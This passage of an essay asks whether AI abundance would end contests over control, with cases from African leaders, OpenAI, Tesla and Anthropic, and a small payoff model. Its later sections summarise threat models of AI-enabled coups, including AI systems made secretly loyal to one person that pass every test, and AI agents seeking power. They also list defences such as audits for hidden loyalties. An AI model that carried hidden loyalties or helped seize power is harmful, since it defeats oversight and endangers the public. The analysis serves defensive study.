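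A refusal is therefore hard to interpret, because a leader may not believe the promise. Charles Taylor, then president of Liberia, accepted exile in Nigeria in 2003 while rebels were attacking his capital and an international court wanted him for war crimes. Three years later Nigeria handed him over at the request of Liberia's new president, Sirleaf, who later won the Ibrahim Prize for her leadership. Taylor is now serving a 50-year sentence. Many people would say that justice required the handover, but any ruler considering a similar offer will know what happened to him.

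Most long-serving rulers fit several explanations at once. Yoweri Museveni took power in Uganda in 1986 and blamed Africa's problems on leaders who overstayed. He has since removed the presidential term and age limits, and in January 2026 he won a seventh consecutive term. His change of mind fits Russell's claim that having power makes people want more of it. But he has also had 40 years to acquire enemies and dependants. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), his son heads the armed forces and has said on social media that he wants the main opposition candidate dead. The family therefore has reason to fear how its opponents would treat it if they took power.

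In March 2020 President Alassane Ouattara of Côte d'Ivoire announced that he would retire, and his party chose the prime minister, Amadou Gon Coulibaly, to run in his place. Coulibaly died that July. Ouattara then ran himself, arguing that a new constitution had reset his term count, and won. He seems to have been willing to leave office to a successor he trusted, which fits a commitment to a cause or to his supporters better than a simple love of office. But he had five years to find another successor, and in October 2025, aged 83, he ran again and won a fourth term.

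Fear of what might happen after leaving office can't easily explain why some former leaders try to return. Peter Mutharika lost the presidency of Malawi in 2020 and could have stayed retired, but he ran again in 2025 and won at 85 (NPR, 2025). He may have wanted power, vindication or the chance to carry out his policies.

### Leaders who left when they could have stayed

Some leaders have given up power without having to, which is the clearest evidence that high office doesn't always create an endless wish for it. South Africa's constitution allowed Mandela a second term, but he retired in 1999 after one. Chissano had governed Mozambique for 18 years and could have stood again in 2004, but chose not to. Ibrahim's prize did not yet exist, so neither man could have stepped down for the money.

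Mandela and Chissano did have other things that the four explanations suggest a leader needs. Each had a successor from his own party, so his cause and his colleagues were reasonably secure, and neither had much reason to expect prison. Both gave up the authority to command but kept a great deal of influence. Mandela mediated in Burundi's civil war after he retired, and Chissano became a United Nations envoy to northern Uganda.

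## What do the disputes over control of AI companies show about motives?

Mandela and Chissano could hand power to colleagues they trusted, but the founders of the leading AI companies have argued for years about which of them to trust with control of AI. Control here means the authority to decide what the most capable systems are built to do, whose instructions they follow and who may use them. Lawsuits and stock-market filings have made many of the founders' private messages and contracts public.

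A founder might fight for control because she wants power, because she doesn't want a rival to have it, or because she wants to protect a mission, such as developing AI safely. If she can take control, all three motives will lead her to do so, but they can lead to different choices when she has alternatives. A founder who only feared a rival should agree to a company structure that would prevent any one person from ever having control, but one who wanted power for herself should not. A founder who cared only about the mission should be willing to hand the company to a capable colleague with the same aims.

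An offer of money would not separate the three, because a founder with any of these motives might turn it down.

### The negotiations at OpenAI in 2017

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders included the investor Sam Altman, the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and to make it benefit humanity. By 2017 they believed they would need billions of dollars for computing power. They agreed to create a for-profit company and began negotiating over who would own and control it.

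Much of the record comes from OpenAI (2024), which published emails and texts while Musk was suing it. OpenAI chose the messages and wrote the account connecting them, so the messages are better evidence than the account. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* adds messages from the court case.

On 28 August 2017, Shivon Zilis, a go-between, sent Musk her notes of a conversation with Brockman and Sutskever. Their only non-negotiable demand seemed to be an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Zilis thought they would accept near-total control by Musk at first, provided he spent five to ten hours a week on the company and was certain to lose that control after two or three years. They did not want him to have more control while giving the company less time. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and told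 her to encourage them to go and start a company.

In mid-September, Musk proposed a board on which he could appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12, or to 16 if it ended up deciding the fate of the world. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him 25% of the influence, which he called his minimum comfort level. He added that if everyone else they had asked to join was truly against them, "we should probably lose".

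This sounds like someone who wants influence but can accept losing a vote, although Musk's proposed rules would have let him keep his majority indefinitely. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so with four of the first seven seats, his appointees could have rejected every newcomer. Nothing in the email suggests that he planned to do this, and the rule would also have stopped him from packing the board with allies. But his partners would have had to rely on his word that he would give up control.

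Brockman and Sutskever objected in an email to Musk and Altman on 20 September that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but they had concluded from the negotiation that absolute control was extremely important to him. They feared that he would change his mind as the company came closer to AGI and keep control "despite current intent to the contrary", much as Russell believed that having power makes people love it more.

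Musk ended the talks nine minutes later. He told them to either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would not fund OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he might be paying for them to create a start-up.

### What each side feared

According to the September email, Musk on one side and Brockman and Sutskever on the other all worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship. In January 2018, Musk wrote that without dramatic action, everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". He wrote this years before his lawsuit, so it is good evidence that he wanted to stop Google.

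Fear of Google doesn't explain why Musk needed control over his own partners. A company that no one person controlled might have competed with Google equally well, and it would also have prevented a dictator from emerging at OpenAI. Musk may have wanted control as a means to beat Google, because he believed that only he could run the company well enough to catch up. The emails don't rule this out.

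Musk's wish to be chief executive is harder to explain by fear of Google alone. Brockman and Sutskever reminded him that he had said he needed the title so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he hated being a chief executive. If their account is correct, he wanted recognised authority enough to take a job he disliked. But making clear who is in charge can also have a practical purpose, because employees and investors need to know whose decision is final.

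Musk also wanted a majority of the shares. Zilis told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60%. According to OpenAI, Musk said on a call that he did not care about the equity personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. OpenAI published no recording or note of the call. If its account is accurate, Musk's wish for money had little to do with consumption. Someone who has every comfort can still lack the money for a project that large, and people in a richer world might just plan larger projects.

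OpenAI says it repeatedly offered Musk shares in the for-profit arm it set up in 2019, and that he declined them. When it sent him the announcement of that arm in advance, he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest. In 2017 he had wanted both wealth and control, so his refusal of shares that came without control suggests he cared more about control. He may also have refused because accepting shares would have made it harder for him to criticise the change to a for-profit structure.

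Brockman and Sutskever were unusually frank about their motives. To work with Musk, they were willing to give up their equity and personal control and make themselves "easily firable". They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had driven their decisions. They had not pressed Musk about control because "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?"

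The abundance argument described them well for a while. They expected their shares to make them rich and stopped worrying about having little say in the company. They changed their minds when they thought about what control of AGI would mean for the rest of the world, because their shares could not make up for the risk of a dictatorship.

They also had doubts about Altman's motives. They wrote that they did not understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him and that his stated reasons had changed, and they asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They had worked closely with him for almost two years and could not tell what he wanted, so people who have read only a few published emails should be cautious about judging his motives.

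### A verdict about dates

Musk resigned as co-chair of OpenAI in February 2018, started a competing company, xAI, in 2023, and sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024. He claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its mission of developing AI for the good of humanity by adding a for-profit arm. Altman and other co-founders answered that Musk had known of the plans all along, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

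The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors unanimously decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late, WMOT (2026) reported. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it on 18 May, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and said he would appeal.

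The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). They therefore did not decide who had been faithful to the mission or why anyone had wanted control.

Musk's reasons for suing are also ambiguous. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and may have wanted it to keep its promises. He also ran a competitor that stood to gain if OpenAI lost. The 2017 record makes it unlikely that he objected in principle to OpenAI making a profit. According to OpenAI, he had his wealth manager register a for-profit company that September as its proposed successor. But he could consistently have trusted a for-profit company under his own control and distrusted one under Altman's.

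In February 2025, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of OpenAI. His lawyers then told the court he would withdraw the bid if the board stopped converting OpenAI into a for-profit company. If he meant it, running OpenAI was not his only aim, because he was willing to leave it under others' control. We cannot tell from the offer whether he wanted to protect the mission or weaken a competitor. Stopping the conversion would have served both aims, because OpenAI would have stayed a nonprofit and found it harder to raise money.

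### Altman's removal and return

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. Stokel-Walker notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that the precise causes remain contested, although an independent review found that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety.

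Sutskever, one of the directors, gave a similar reason in a pretrial deposition in October 2025. He said he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. But three days after the dismissal, he signed the employees' letter calling for Altman's return and wrote publicly that he never intended to harm OpenAI. He seems to have cared more about keeping the organisation together than about winning.

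Money does not obviously explain Altman's return, since he had told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI. He may have returned because he wanted power, or because he wanted to finish his work, clear his name or keep the company from collapsing.

During the crisis, executives warned the board that OpenAI might not survive without Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed him, answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission, The New York Times reported at the time. Her remark fits a commitment to the mission much better than a desire for power over OpenAI, which would have required the company to survive. However, she made it during a heated argument, and the board eventually took Altman back.

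OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not make the dismissal last because nearly all the employees threatened to leave. These employees helped decide who controlled the company, even though they would never control it themselves. They acted out of loyalty and perhaps partly to protect their wealth, since many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

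OpenAI separated ownership from control more formally when it reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation now holds 26% of the business but can appoint and remove all of its directors. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model. Under the company's safety framework, however, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Stokel-Walker warns that having a legal right to intervene is different from using it.

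### Musk's votes at Tesla

Musk has described his wish for control most openly at Tesla, the electric-car company that he wants to make a leader in AI and robots. In January 2024, when he owned about 13% of its shares, he wrote on X that he was uncomfortable pursuing that goal without about 25% of the votes. He wanted enough votes to be influential, but few enough that other shareholders could still overturn him. Without that share, he said, he would prefer to build products outside Tesla.

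On Tesla's earnings call in October 2025, Elon Musk said he did not want to build a "robot army" and then have shareholders remove him, perhaps on the recommendation of the firms that advise large investors how to vote. He said he wanted strong influence over the robots rather than control, and that he was not going to spend the money from the share award Tesla had proposed for him. Shareholders approved the award the following month. If Tesla meets a series of very ambitious targets, it could be worth about $1 trillion and raise his share of the votes to about a quarter.

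Tesla's award to Musk combines money with votes, so accepting it doesn't show which he wanted. In a 2024 post, he wrote that he would be fine with a second class of shares carrying extra votes, but had heard that Delaware law did not allow Tesla to create one after going public. If he was sincere, he would have accepted the votes without the extra wealth.

Musk asked for a quarter of the influence at OpenAI in 2017 and at Tesla seven years later. At Tesla, he was chief executive and the many small shareholders rarely all voted the same way, so a quarter of the votes would have left him in charge unless most of the other shareholders united against him. Asking for less than a permanent majority therefore does not necessarily show that his wish for power had limits.

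His stated worry was that other people would remove him, which resembles the interference aversion economists have measured in experiments. The worry could also have been about the mission, if he believed the robots would be less safe without him. He did not name a rival he feared would take them over. His threat to build the products elsewhere suggests that he wanted a say over the AI wherever he built it, but it was also a way to pressure shareholders.

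### How Anthropic's founders separated wealth from votes

Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, gives the clearest example of people arranging to give up wealth while keeping control. Its seven founders left OpenAI in 2020. In October 2026 they filed to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains what each class does.

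| Class | Who holds it | What it controls | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the vote on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election of four of the seven directors | No |
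| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |

Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give 80% of their shares to philanthropic causes. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, estimates that together they held about 1.69 billion shares. At the $83 a share that investors paid in November, those shares would be worth about $140 billion. After giving away 80%, the founders would have about $28 billion left, or $4 billion each.

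The pledge would therefore barely limit what the founders can spend on themselves, since each would keep 400 times the $10 million that was enough for most people in most of the countries Bain and Bongiorno surveyed. It is also voluntary and revocable. Sataua reports that the founders could fulfil it through private foundations, among other routes, and a donor who runs a foundation still decides who gets its money. Founders who ran their own foundations would give up wealth they could have spent on themselves but keep a good deal of influence.

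The founders' voting power does not depend on how many shares they keep. Together they owned roughly a tenth of the company. A founder can give away 98% of their stake and still help decide how the Class F share votes. If all seven did so, they would own about 0.2% of the company but still have 50.1% of the vote on general matters.

Investors, by contrast, were willing to buy a share of the wealth from AI without any real say in how Anthropic develops it. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed the offering after the sale of 1.127 billion Class A shares for about $93.5 billion. The company had warned buyers that they would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote.

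It is harder to say why the founders wanted the votes. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the company calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in the filing and warns that its decisions may conflict with investors' financial interests. Investors who controlled a public company might make it release a profitable but dangerous model, so founders who cared about safety would have good reason to want the votes. But founders who simply enjoyed being in charge could give the same reason, and might sincerely believe it.

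Several features of the structure are hard to explain by a love of personal power. The Class F share helps to elect only three of the seven directors. Seven founders decide by majority how to vote it, an arrangement that a founder who wanted to rule alone would not choose. If they can't agree, the vote follows the split among the other shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

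The provisions for the years after the founders leave are better evidence of their motives. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups whose members serve staggered three-year terms. An outsider who bought most of the voting shares could not replace the whole board at once. This arrangement cannot give the founders power, because it takes effect only after most of them have left. It fits a wish to protect the mission or to keep the company away from people they distrust, and perhaps a wish to leave a legacy.

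Other features give the founders more control than they obviously need to protect the mission. They could have let the trust elect every director, but they kept a vote of their own. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. The founders also helped to choose the first trustees. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such consequential decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders may have kept their votes to avoid that gamble, or because they wanted the power.

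If the trustees wanted a decision that would reduce the founders' authority but that the founders thought harmless to the mission, the founders' response would be better evidence of their motives than any statement in a filing. Founders who cared only about the mission should let the decision go ahead.

### The disputes that stay private

OpenAI, Tesla and Anthropic are not independent cases. Musk was at the centre of two of them, and Anthropic's founders used to work at OpenAI. These people all chose to start or lead an ambitious company, so they probably wanted influence more than most people do, whatever they wanted it for.

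Disputes also attract more attention than agreements. Suppose 100 groups of founders argue about control, 90 compromise, and five of the other ten go to court. The public will read the emails of those five and may conclude that founders never compromise. Someone who quietly gives up a board seat or accepts a smaller role gives journalists little to report. Even the published documents come mostly from people with a reason to make an opponent look power-hungry.

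Brockman and Sutskever offered to give up their shares and make themselves easy to fire. Such concessions usually stay private, but this one became public because the negotiations failed and Musk later took OpenAI to court.

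## Would shared abundance end the contest over who controls advanced AI?

Drexler's model includes only resources, so it can't account for founders who plan to give away most of their shares but keep their votes. To include them, let *M* be everything that goods can add to a person's life, and suppose AI has made the world so rich that a fair share provides all of it. Let *B* be the value a leader puts on complete control of AI, whether because she enjoys power, wants to advance a cause or wants to keep a rival out. Half of that control is worth half of *B* to her.

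Nobody has measured *M* or *B*, so the model can illustrate how the two motives interact but can't predict what a real leader would do.

### What losers keep

Suppose two leaders each value everything money can buy at *M* and full control of advanced AI at *B*. If they share control equally, each gets *M* + *B*/2. Suppose instead that one of them tries to seize full control, with a 75% chance of getting *M* + *B* and a 25% chance of getting nothing. The attempt is worth 0.75 × (*M* + *B*) to her on average, which is more than *M* + *B*/2 only if *B* is greater than *M*, meaning that she values control of AI more than everything money can buy.

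Someone who cares less about control needs better odds to justify a grab. If *M* is 100 points and *B* is 10, sharing is worth 105 points and a successful grab 110, so she should try only if her chance of success is above 95%. She would be risking 105 points to gain 5, so abundance restrains her as Drexler hopes.

Now suppose a treaty lets both leaders keep their wealth whoever wins control. An attack with a 75% chance of success is then worth 107.5 points, so she should make it. The risk of losing her wealth no longer deters her, and control is all she can lose. She should therefore attack whenever her odds are better than even, however little she cares about control.

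But fear of losing can also start fights. Suppose another leader with the same values thinks her rival has a 50% chance of seizing control if she waits, and that she has a 60% chance of seizing it herself if she attacks first. If losers lose everything, attacking is worth 13.5 points more than waiting. If losers keep their wealth, it is worth only 3.5 points more. The table compares these two rules with a third that fully protects victims but fines attackers who fail.

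| What a loser keeps | Leader who fears no attack (75% odds) | Leader who fears an attack (60% odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Shares: 105 against 82.5 | Attacks: 66 against 52.5 |
| All her wealth | Attacks: 107.5 against 105 | Attacks: 106 against 102.5 |
| All her wealth, or 88% of it if she attacked first | Shares: 105 against 104.5 | Waits: 102.5 against 101.2 |

A small fine is enough to keep the peace here because neither leader cares much about control. In practice, both sides would claim self-defence, and somebody would have to decide who was telling the truth. A fine also can't deter a leader who is nearly certain to win. At 99% odds, an attack is worth 108.9 points to her even if she would lose everything if it failed.

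The treaty also needs someone to enforce it. A leader who has won complete control can break any promise she made beforehand. She might keep this one, because in a world a thousand times richer she could leave her rivals very comfortable at little cost to herself. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on AI and political power, advises people to worry about the long-run stability of "any arrangement where you have no power". A frightened leader who takes that advice will still want some control, if only to protect her wealth.

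### Wanting autonomy, and gambling with control

If both leaders want only autonomy, they have no reason to compete for control. Each can run her own life without running the other's, so seizing power would gain her nothing. Lammers's research and the card game in Cologne both suggest that many people who seem to want power would be satisfied with autonomy.

Some decisions about AI, however, are harder to divide among individuals. Each person can choose what her own AI assistant does for her, but a country has to make one decision about who commands its automated army. Whoever makes that decision interferes with everyone else. People who want autonomy would need a veto over such decisions. Two people can both have a veto, although they may then fail to decide anything.

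The results also depend on whether half the control is worth half as much as all of it. Suppose a leader mainly wants to block decisions that would be terrible for her. Half the control might be worth 70% of *B* to her, because it might be enough to block them. Even if losers keep their wealth, she should then attack only if her chance of success is above 70%. Another leader wants to remake society according to a plan that her rival would always obstruct. Half the control might be worth only 25% of *B* to her, so she should attack if her chance of success is above 25%.

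If failure would also cost them their wealth, and they value complete control as much as wealth, these thresholds rise to 85% and about 63%. A dislike of gambling with control can therefore deter conflict when wealth no longer does. The experiments that put a price on power don't show which attitude is more common among leaders.

### Why democracies survive in rich countries

The strongest case that abundance makes control less important comes from the history of democracy. In *Capitalism, Development, and Democracy*, Przeworski (2004) studied 199 countries between 1946 and 1999. No democracy had ever fallen in a country with an income per head above $6,055 in 1985 dollars, Argentina's level in 1976, although 35 democracies had spent a total of about 1,000 years above it. About 70 democracies had collapsed in poorer countries. Below $1,000, a democracy had about a 9% chance of collapsing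 in any given year.

One explanation is that losing an election harms people less in a rich country. The Social Science Research Council essay *Anxieties of Democracy and Distribution* quotes the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset, who thought that with enough wealth people could accept that "it does not matter too much which side is in power". If this is right, *B* shrinks as people get richer.

Przeworski's own explanation depends on what happens to people who back a coup that fails. Rich people who would pay less tax under a dictatorship might ask the army to take over, but the army may turn against them, and they may lose their capital. Przeworski warns that his argument relies crucially on the assumption that they would then enjoy their income less because they would have to work for it. A factory owner, for example, might become an engineer in his former factory. The richer the country,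 the more he would lose, so the more tax he will tolerate before he risks a coup.

Advanced AI could remove that deterrent. If machines do the work, the former factory owner doesn't have to become an engineer, and if everybody is rich, he can live very well after his coup has failed. He may still go to prison, but that depends on the courts, not the country's wealth. In a later version of the model, *Democracy as an equilibrium* (Przeworski, 2005) concluded that democracy can endure without a constitution because the parties limit their own demands when too much is at stake. Constitutions might become much more important if people had less to lose.

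Wealth also doesn't reliably turn dictatorships into democracies. Przeworski found that dictatorships that made their countries richer were no more likely to fall, and Singapore's survived at an income of $18,300 per person. The evidence is uncertain because there have been few rich dictatorships, but it suggests that growth may preserve whatever form of government a country already has. If so, who controls AI when the wealth arrives matters more than how much wealth there is.

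The data also end in 1999. Elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their own power have since become a more common threat to democracy than classic coups, according to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose control of the computer systems they depend on. Przeworski has not concluded from this that democracy is generally breaking down. In an ECPS interview, *Professor Przeworski*, he says that up to half the people in a democracy are always dissatisfied with its results.

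### One basket

The SSRC essay casts doubt on explanations that treat "the rich" and "the poor" as if each group could act together. It focuses instead on the politicians who have to leave office. When Jimmy Carter lost the American presidency in 1980, he could write books, create foundations and join company boards, but a president who loses office in a poor country may lose everything.

Democracy often struggles in countries that depend on oil, even when they are rich. Nearly all the wealth comes from one source that the government controls, so members of the elite need political power to keep their wealth. This gives people a strong incentive to fight over who controls that source. An economy that depends on a few AI systems could have the same problem, however wealthy it is.

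A few companies already supply most of the chips and computing capacity for AI. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Nvidia chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI. Someone would therefore need to control only a few companies to control most of the supply. Market share doesn't measure political power, though, because these companies still compete with one another and have to obey governments.

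### What rich countries still fight over

Rich countries still fight, but they tend to fight over different things. Gartzke (2023) argues in *Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict* that economic development makes conquest less profitable. A rich country can usually buy oil or minerals for less than it would cost to occupy the land they come from. In earlier work, he found that developed countries were less willing to fight over territory but more inclined to fight far from home over policy, such as how other countries govern themselves and whom they support. This may be partly because poor countries can't afford to send armies across the world.

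One encouraging finding in his new results is that wars involving developed countries kill fewer soldiers on both sides, probably because most policy disputes are not important enough to justify heavy losses. He makes an exception for the world wars and the Cold War, when the policies at stake were fundamental. A dispute over who controls the most capable AI could easily be another exception.

Conflicts over policy leave more room for agreement than conflicts over goods. Gartzke gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq fought alone, because any ally would have wanted a share of Kuwait's oil and cash. The United States formed a coalition with 33 other countries. They all wanted Kuwait's borders restored, and they could achieve that without having to divide anything among themselves.

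*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) makes a similar point about power. If friends ordering a pizza together all like the same toppings, and each is meek enough to go along with any suggestion, then each has complete power over the order. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't give way, because one person can then be sure of getting what she wants only if the others can't prevent it.

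People competing to control advanced AI may want different things from it. Abundance could give them less to disagree about, since they could all have hospitals and high-speed trains. But it wouldn't settle whether AI systems should enforce a religion, or whether they should obey a parliament or a party.

The Intelligence Curse is more pessimistic, arguing that neither competition nor greed has "any intrinsic stopping point". As evidence, it points out that tensions between countries have risen sharply while the world is richer than ever. This is a fair warning against expecting wealth to bring peace automatically, but it doesn't test Drexler's argument, which is about leaders who expect far greater growth.

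### Can strong defences make unequal power safe?

Drexler's best reply to people who expect a struggle for control is that nobody gains from an attack that is likely to fail. Good defences therefore restrain even people whom no amount of wealth would satisfy. In the model, if losers keep their wealth, a leader who values half the control at half of *B* will attack only if her chance of winning is above 50%, even if she cares about control a thousand times more than about goods.

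Defenders don't need to be as rich as attackers. During the Cold War, France had several hundred nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands, but France needed only enough to deter an attack. Wealth doesn't have to be split evenly if everyone can afford that much protection, and a thousandfold increase in wealth would make protection far more affordable.

In his later essays, Drexler argues that nobody can be sure how AI will develop or perform in war, and that this uncertainty makes cooperation safer than trying to win an arms race. He also recommends structured transparency, letting others check particular facts without showing them everything. He doesn't claim that sharing resources would be enough. In a note to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he accepts that religion, ethnicity, grievance and fear now cause conflicts partly on their own, and that the effects of competition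 for resources would continue even if that competition ended.

The main objection is that AI may favour attackers. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), whoever first developed a superintelligent system could use it to stop all other AI programmes by force. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack can give the attacker control of a country's weapons as well as disable them. A country that doubled its fleet of autonomous drones for protection might only double the number its enemy could steal. French missiles carried less of this risk because people had to launch them.

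Defence against other countries is also no protection against the people who command it.

### Rulers who no longer need helpers

Even dictators depend on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to produce things. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could end this dependence. A ruler could replace all these people with systems that obey only her.

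Suppose a general can seize control only with the help of other officers, who demand half of it in return. In the model, success then gives her *M* + *B*/2, the same as she would get by sharing control peacefully, so she has no reason to risk it. If obedient machines can replace the officers, she keeps all the control. Her odds also improve, because nobody in her army will warn the president or refuse to fire on a crowd.

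In the past, new weapons changed how many helpers a ruler needed. The Intelligence Curse describes research by MacInnes and colleagues on ancient armies. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could have bronze weapons, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron weapons were plentiful enough to arm large numbers of infantry, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. An army of machines would concentrate power even more than bronze weapons did, because a ruler would not need even a small elite of fighters to agree.

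Forethought describes three ways AI could make a coup easier. In the first and most open, a government builds military systems that put the head of state's orders above the law, perhaps in a hurry during a crisis. In the second, the head of an AI company replaces her engineers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to her. That generation does the same to its successors, and eventually an army buys systems that have passed every test but are still loyal to her. In the third, a few people have far better AI than anyone else and use it to plan strategy, invent weapons or break into the army's computers.

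Seizing power would not require control of every weapon. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters persuaded other forces not to intervene. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use AI systems internally, warns that a small group could carry out a coup without the many conspirators once required. It adds that power could change hands without anyone planning it if a government came to depend on AI for its most important operations.

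Ordinary people would lose influence too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains that governments can't treat their police and soldiers, or the population they recruit them from, too badly, because the security forces could overthrow the government or let others do it. Machines that replaced police and soldiers would have no family among the protesters. A government with advanced AI might also predict protests and stop them before they had any effect.

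*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a related conclusion by formally modeling bargaining between people and AI systems. In the model, people who are easy to replace have little bargaining power, while an elite that controls the computers and their supply chain keeps its power for much longer. People can then be better off on average than before AI, even though most are worse off. A thousandfold rise in the world's wealth would therefore not guarantee anyone a share.

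The outcomes these arguments describe might not happen. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that strong competition between AI companies could keep good systems in many hands. People plotting to seize power may also hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power doesn't by itself show that a catastrophe would follow. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how the power would do harm and why the usual ways of correcting it would fail. Replacing human helpers with AI would explain much of this, because soldiers refusing orders and workers striking are two of the most important checks on a ruler.

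### A good chance of nearly absolute power

In ordinary politics, seeking more power is often a bad way to get what one wants, because it is risky and rules out a quiet private life. Tarsney shows why this changes when someone has a good chance of absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. He is writing about AI agents, but his argument applies to anyone who chooses whatever gives the best average result by their own values. No situation is better for such a person than absolute power, because they can use it to bring about whatever they like best, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good.

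This gives people a reason to seek control even if they get no pleasure from it. Absolute power would help a leader whether she wanted to end all disease, convert the world or protect her grandchildren. People who want power only as a means might also grab it if the chance were good enough.

Tarsney makes exceptions for people who already expect a very desirable life without seeking power, and for cases where seeking it would have very large downsides. Abundance could put people in the first group if their goals are mainly personal, such as comfort, health and time with friends. It would do much less for someone who wants to change how other people live. People may also have moral objections to seizing power, which Tarsney's main results leave out.

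Some people hope that a completely secure ruler would have no further use for harsh control. According to the argument set out in the 80,000 Hours profile, autocrats censor and torture people partly to stay in power, so a ruler whom nobody could ever remove would have no rational reason to do either. She could let everyone live better than today's billionaires. This argument applies Hobbes's account of power to a ruler who has no insecurity, and it deserves some weight because fear explains a good deal of repression.

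But security also removes her reasons to treat people well. According to the same profile, a ruler who can't lose power faces no consequences for disregarding other people's interests when they become inconvenient. She might still act out of spite or fanaticism, and some people enjoy power over others for its own sake. Her subjects would have to depend on her kindness and that of her successors.

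Abundance could also end the contest if most people stopped taking part. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar describes a future America where the candidate who offers voters the most material benefits wins, and people go along with it "because they're getting rich". Meanwhile, a small group decides on foreign policy and investment and shapes what everyone believes, and nobody fights them for control.

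### Matching remedies to motives

People who want autonomy need protection from other people's decisions, including government decisions carried out through AI. Forethought recommends training AI systems to obey the law and barring governments from using them for partisan purposes. Rules like these could protect a citizen's private life without giving her any power over others. They will last only if somebody can enforce them against the government. The Intelligence Curse therefore recommends technologies that keep ordinary people economically useful, because a government that needs its citizens' work has a reason to respect their rights.

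Leaders who fear their rivals need defences they can check. Forethought suggests that AI companies tell trusted outsiders what their systems can do and how much computing power each use receives. Independent auditors could examine the systems for hidden loyalties, and several people could keep a digital fingerprint of each finished system so that later tampering would show. Governments could also use AI to find and repair weaknesses in important computer systems before deploying autonomous weapons. Reassuring rivals about this work is hard, because an attacker also begins by looking for weaknesses.

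These measures would not satisfy someone who enjoys power, but dividing authority could limit how much she can take. Under Forethought's proposals, no single person would command enough military AI to stage a coup. Some orders would need the approval of several senior officials, and judges might have a veto. The army would use AI from more than one company, so that secret loyalties in one company's AI could not spread through the whole force. A person who likes power could still have some as one of those officials.

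*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that dividing authority helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Suppose a court can cancel a rogue system's access codes, a second supplier can take over its work and engineers can cut off its electricity. If all three rely on the same cloud company, a general who has that company's help can block them all. Officials might still sign orders, but the company's computers would determine which ones could be carried out.

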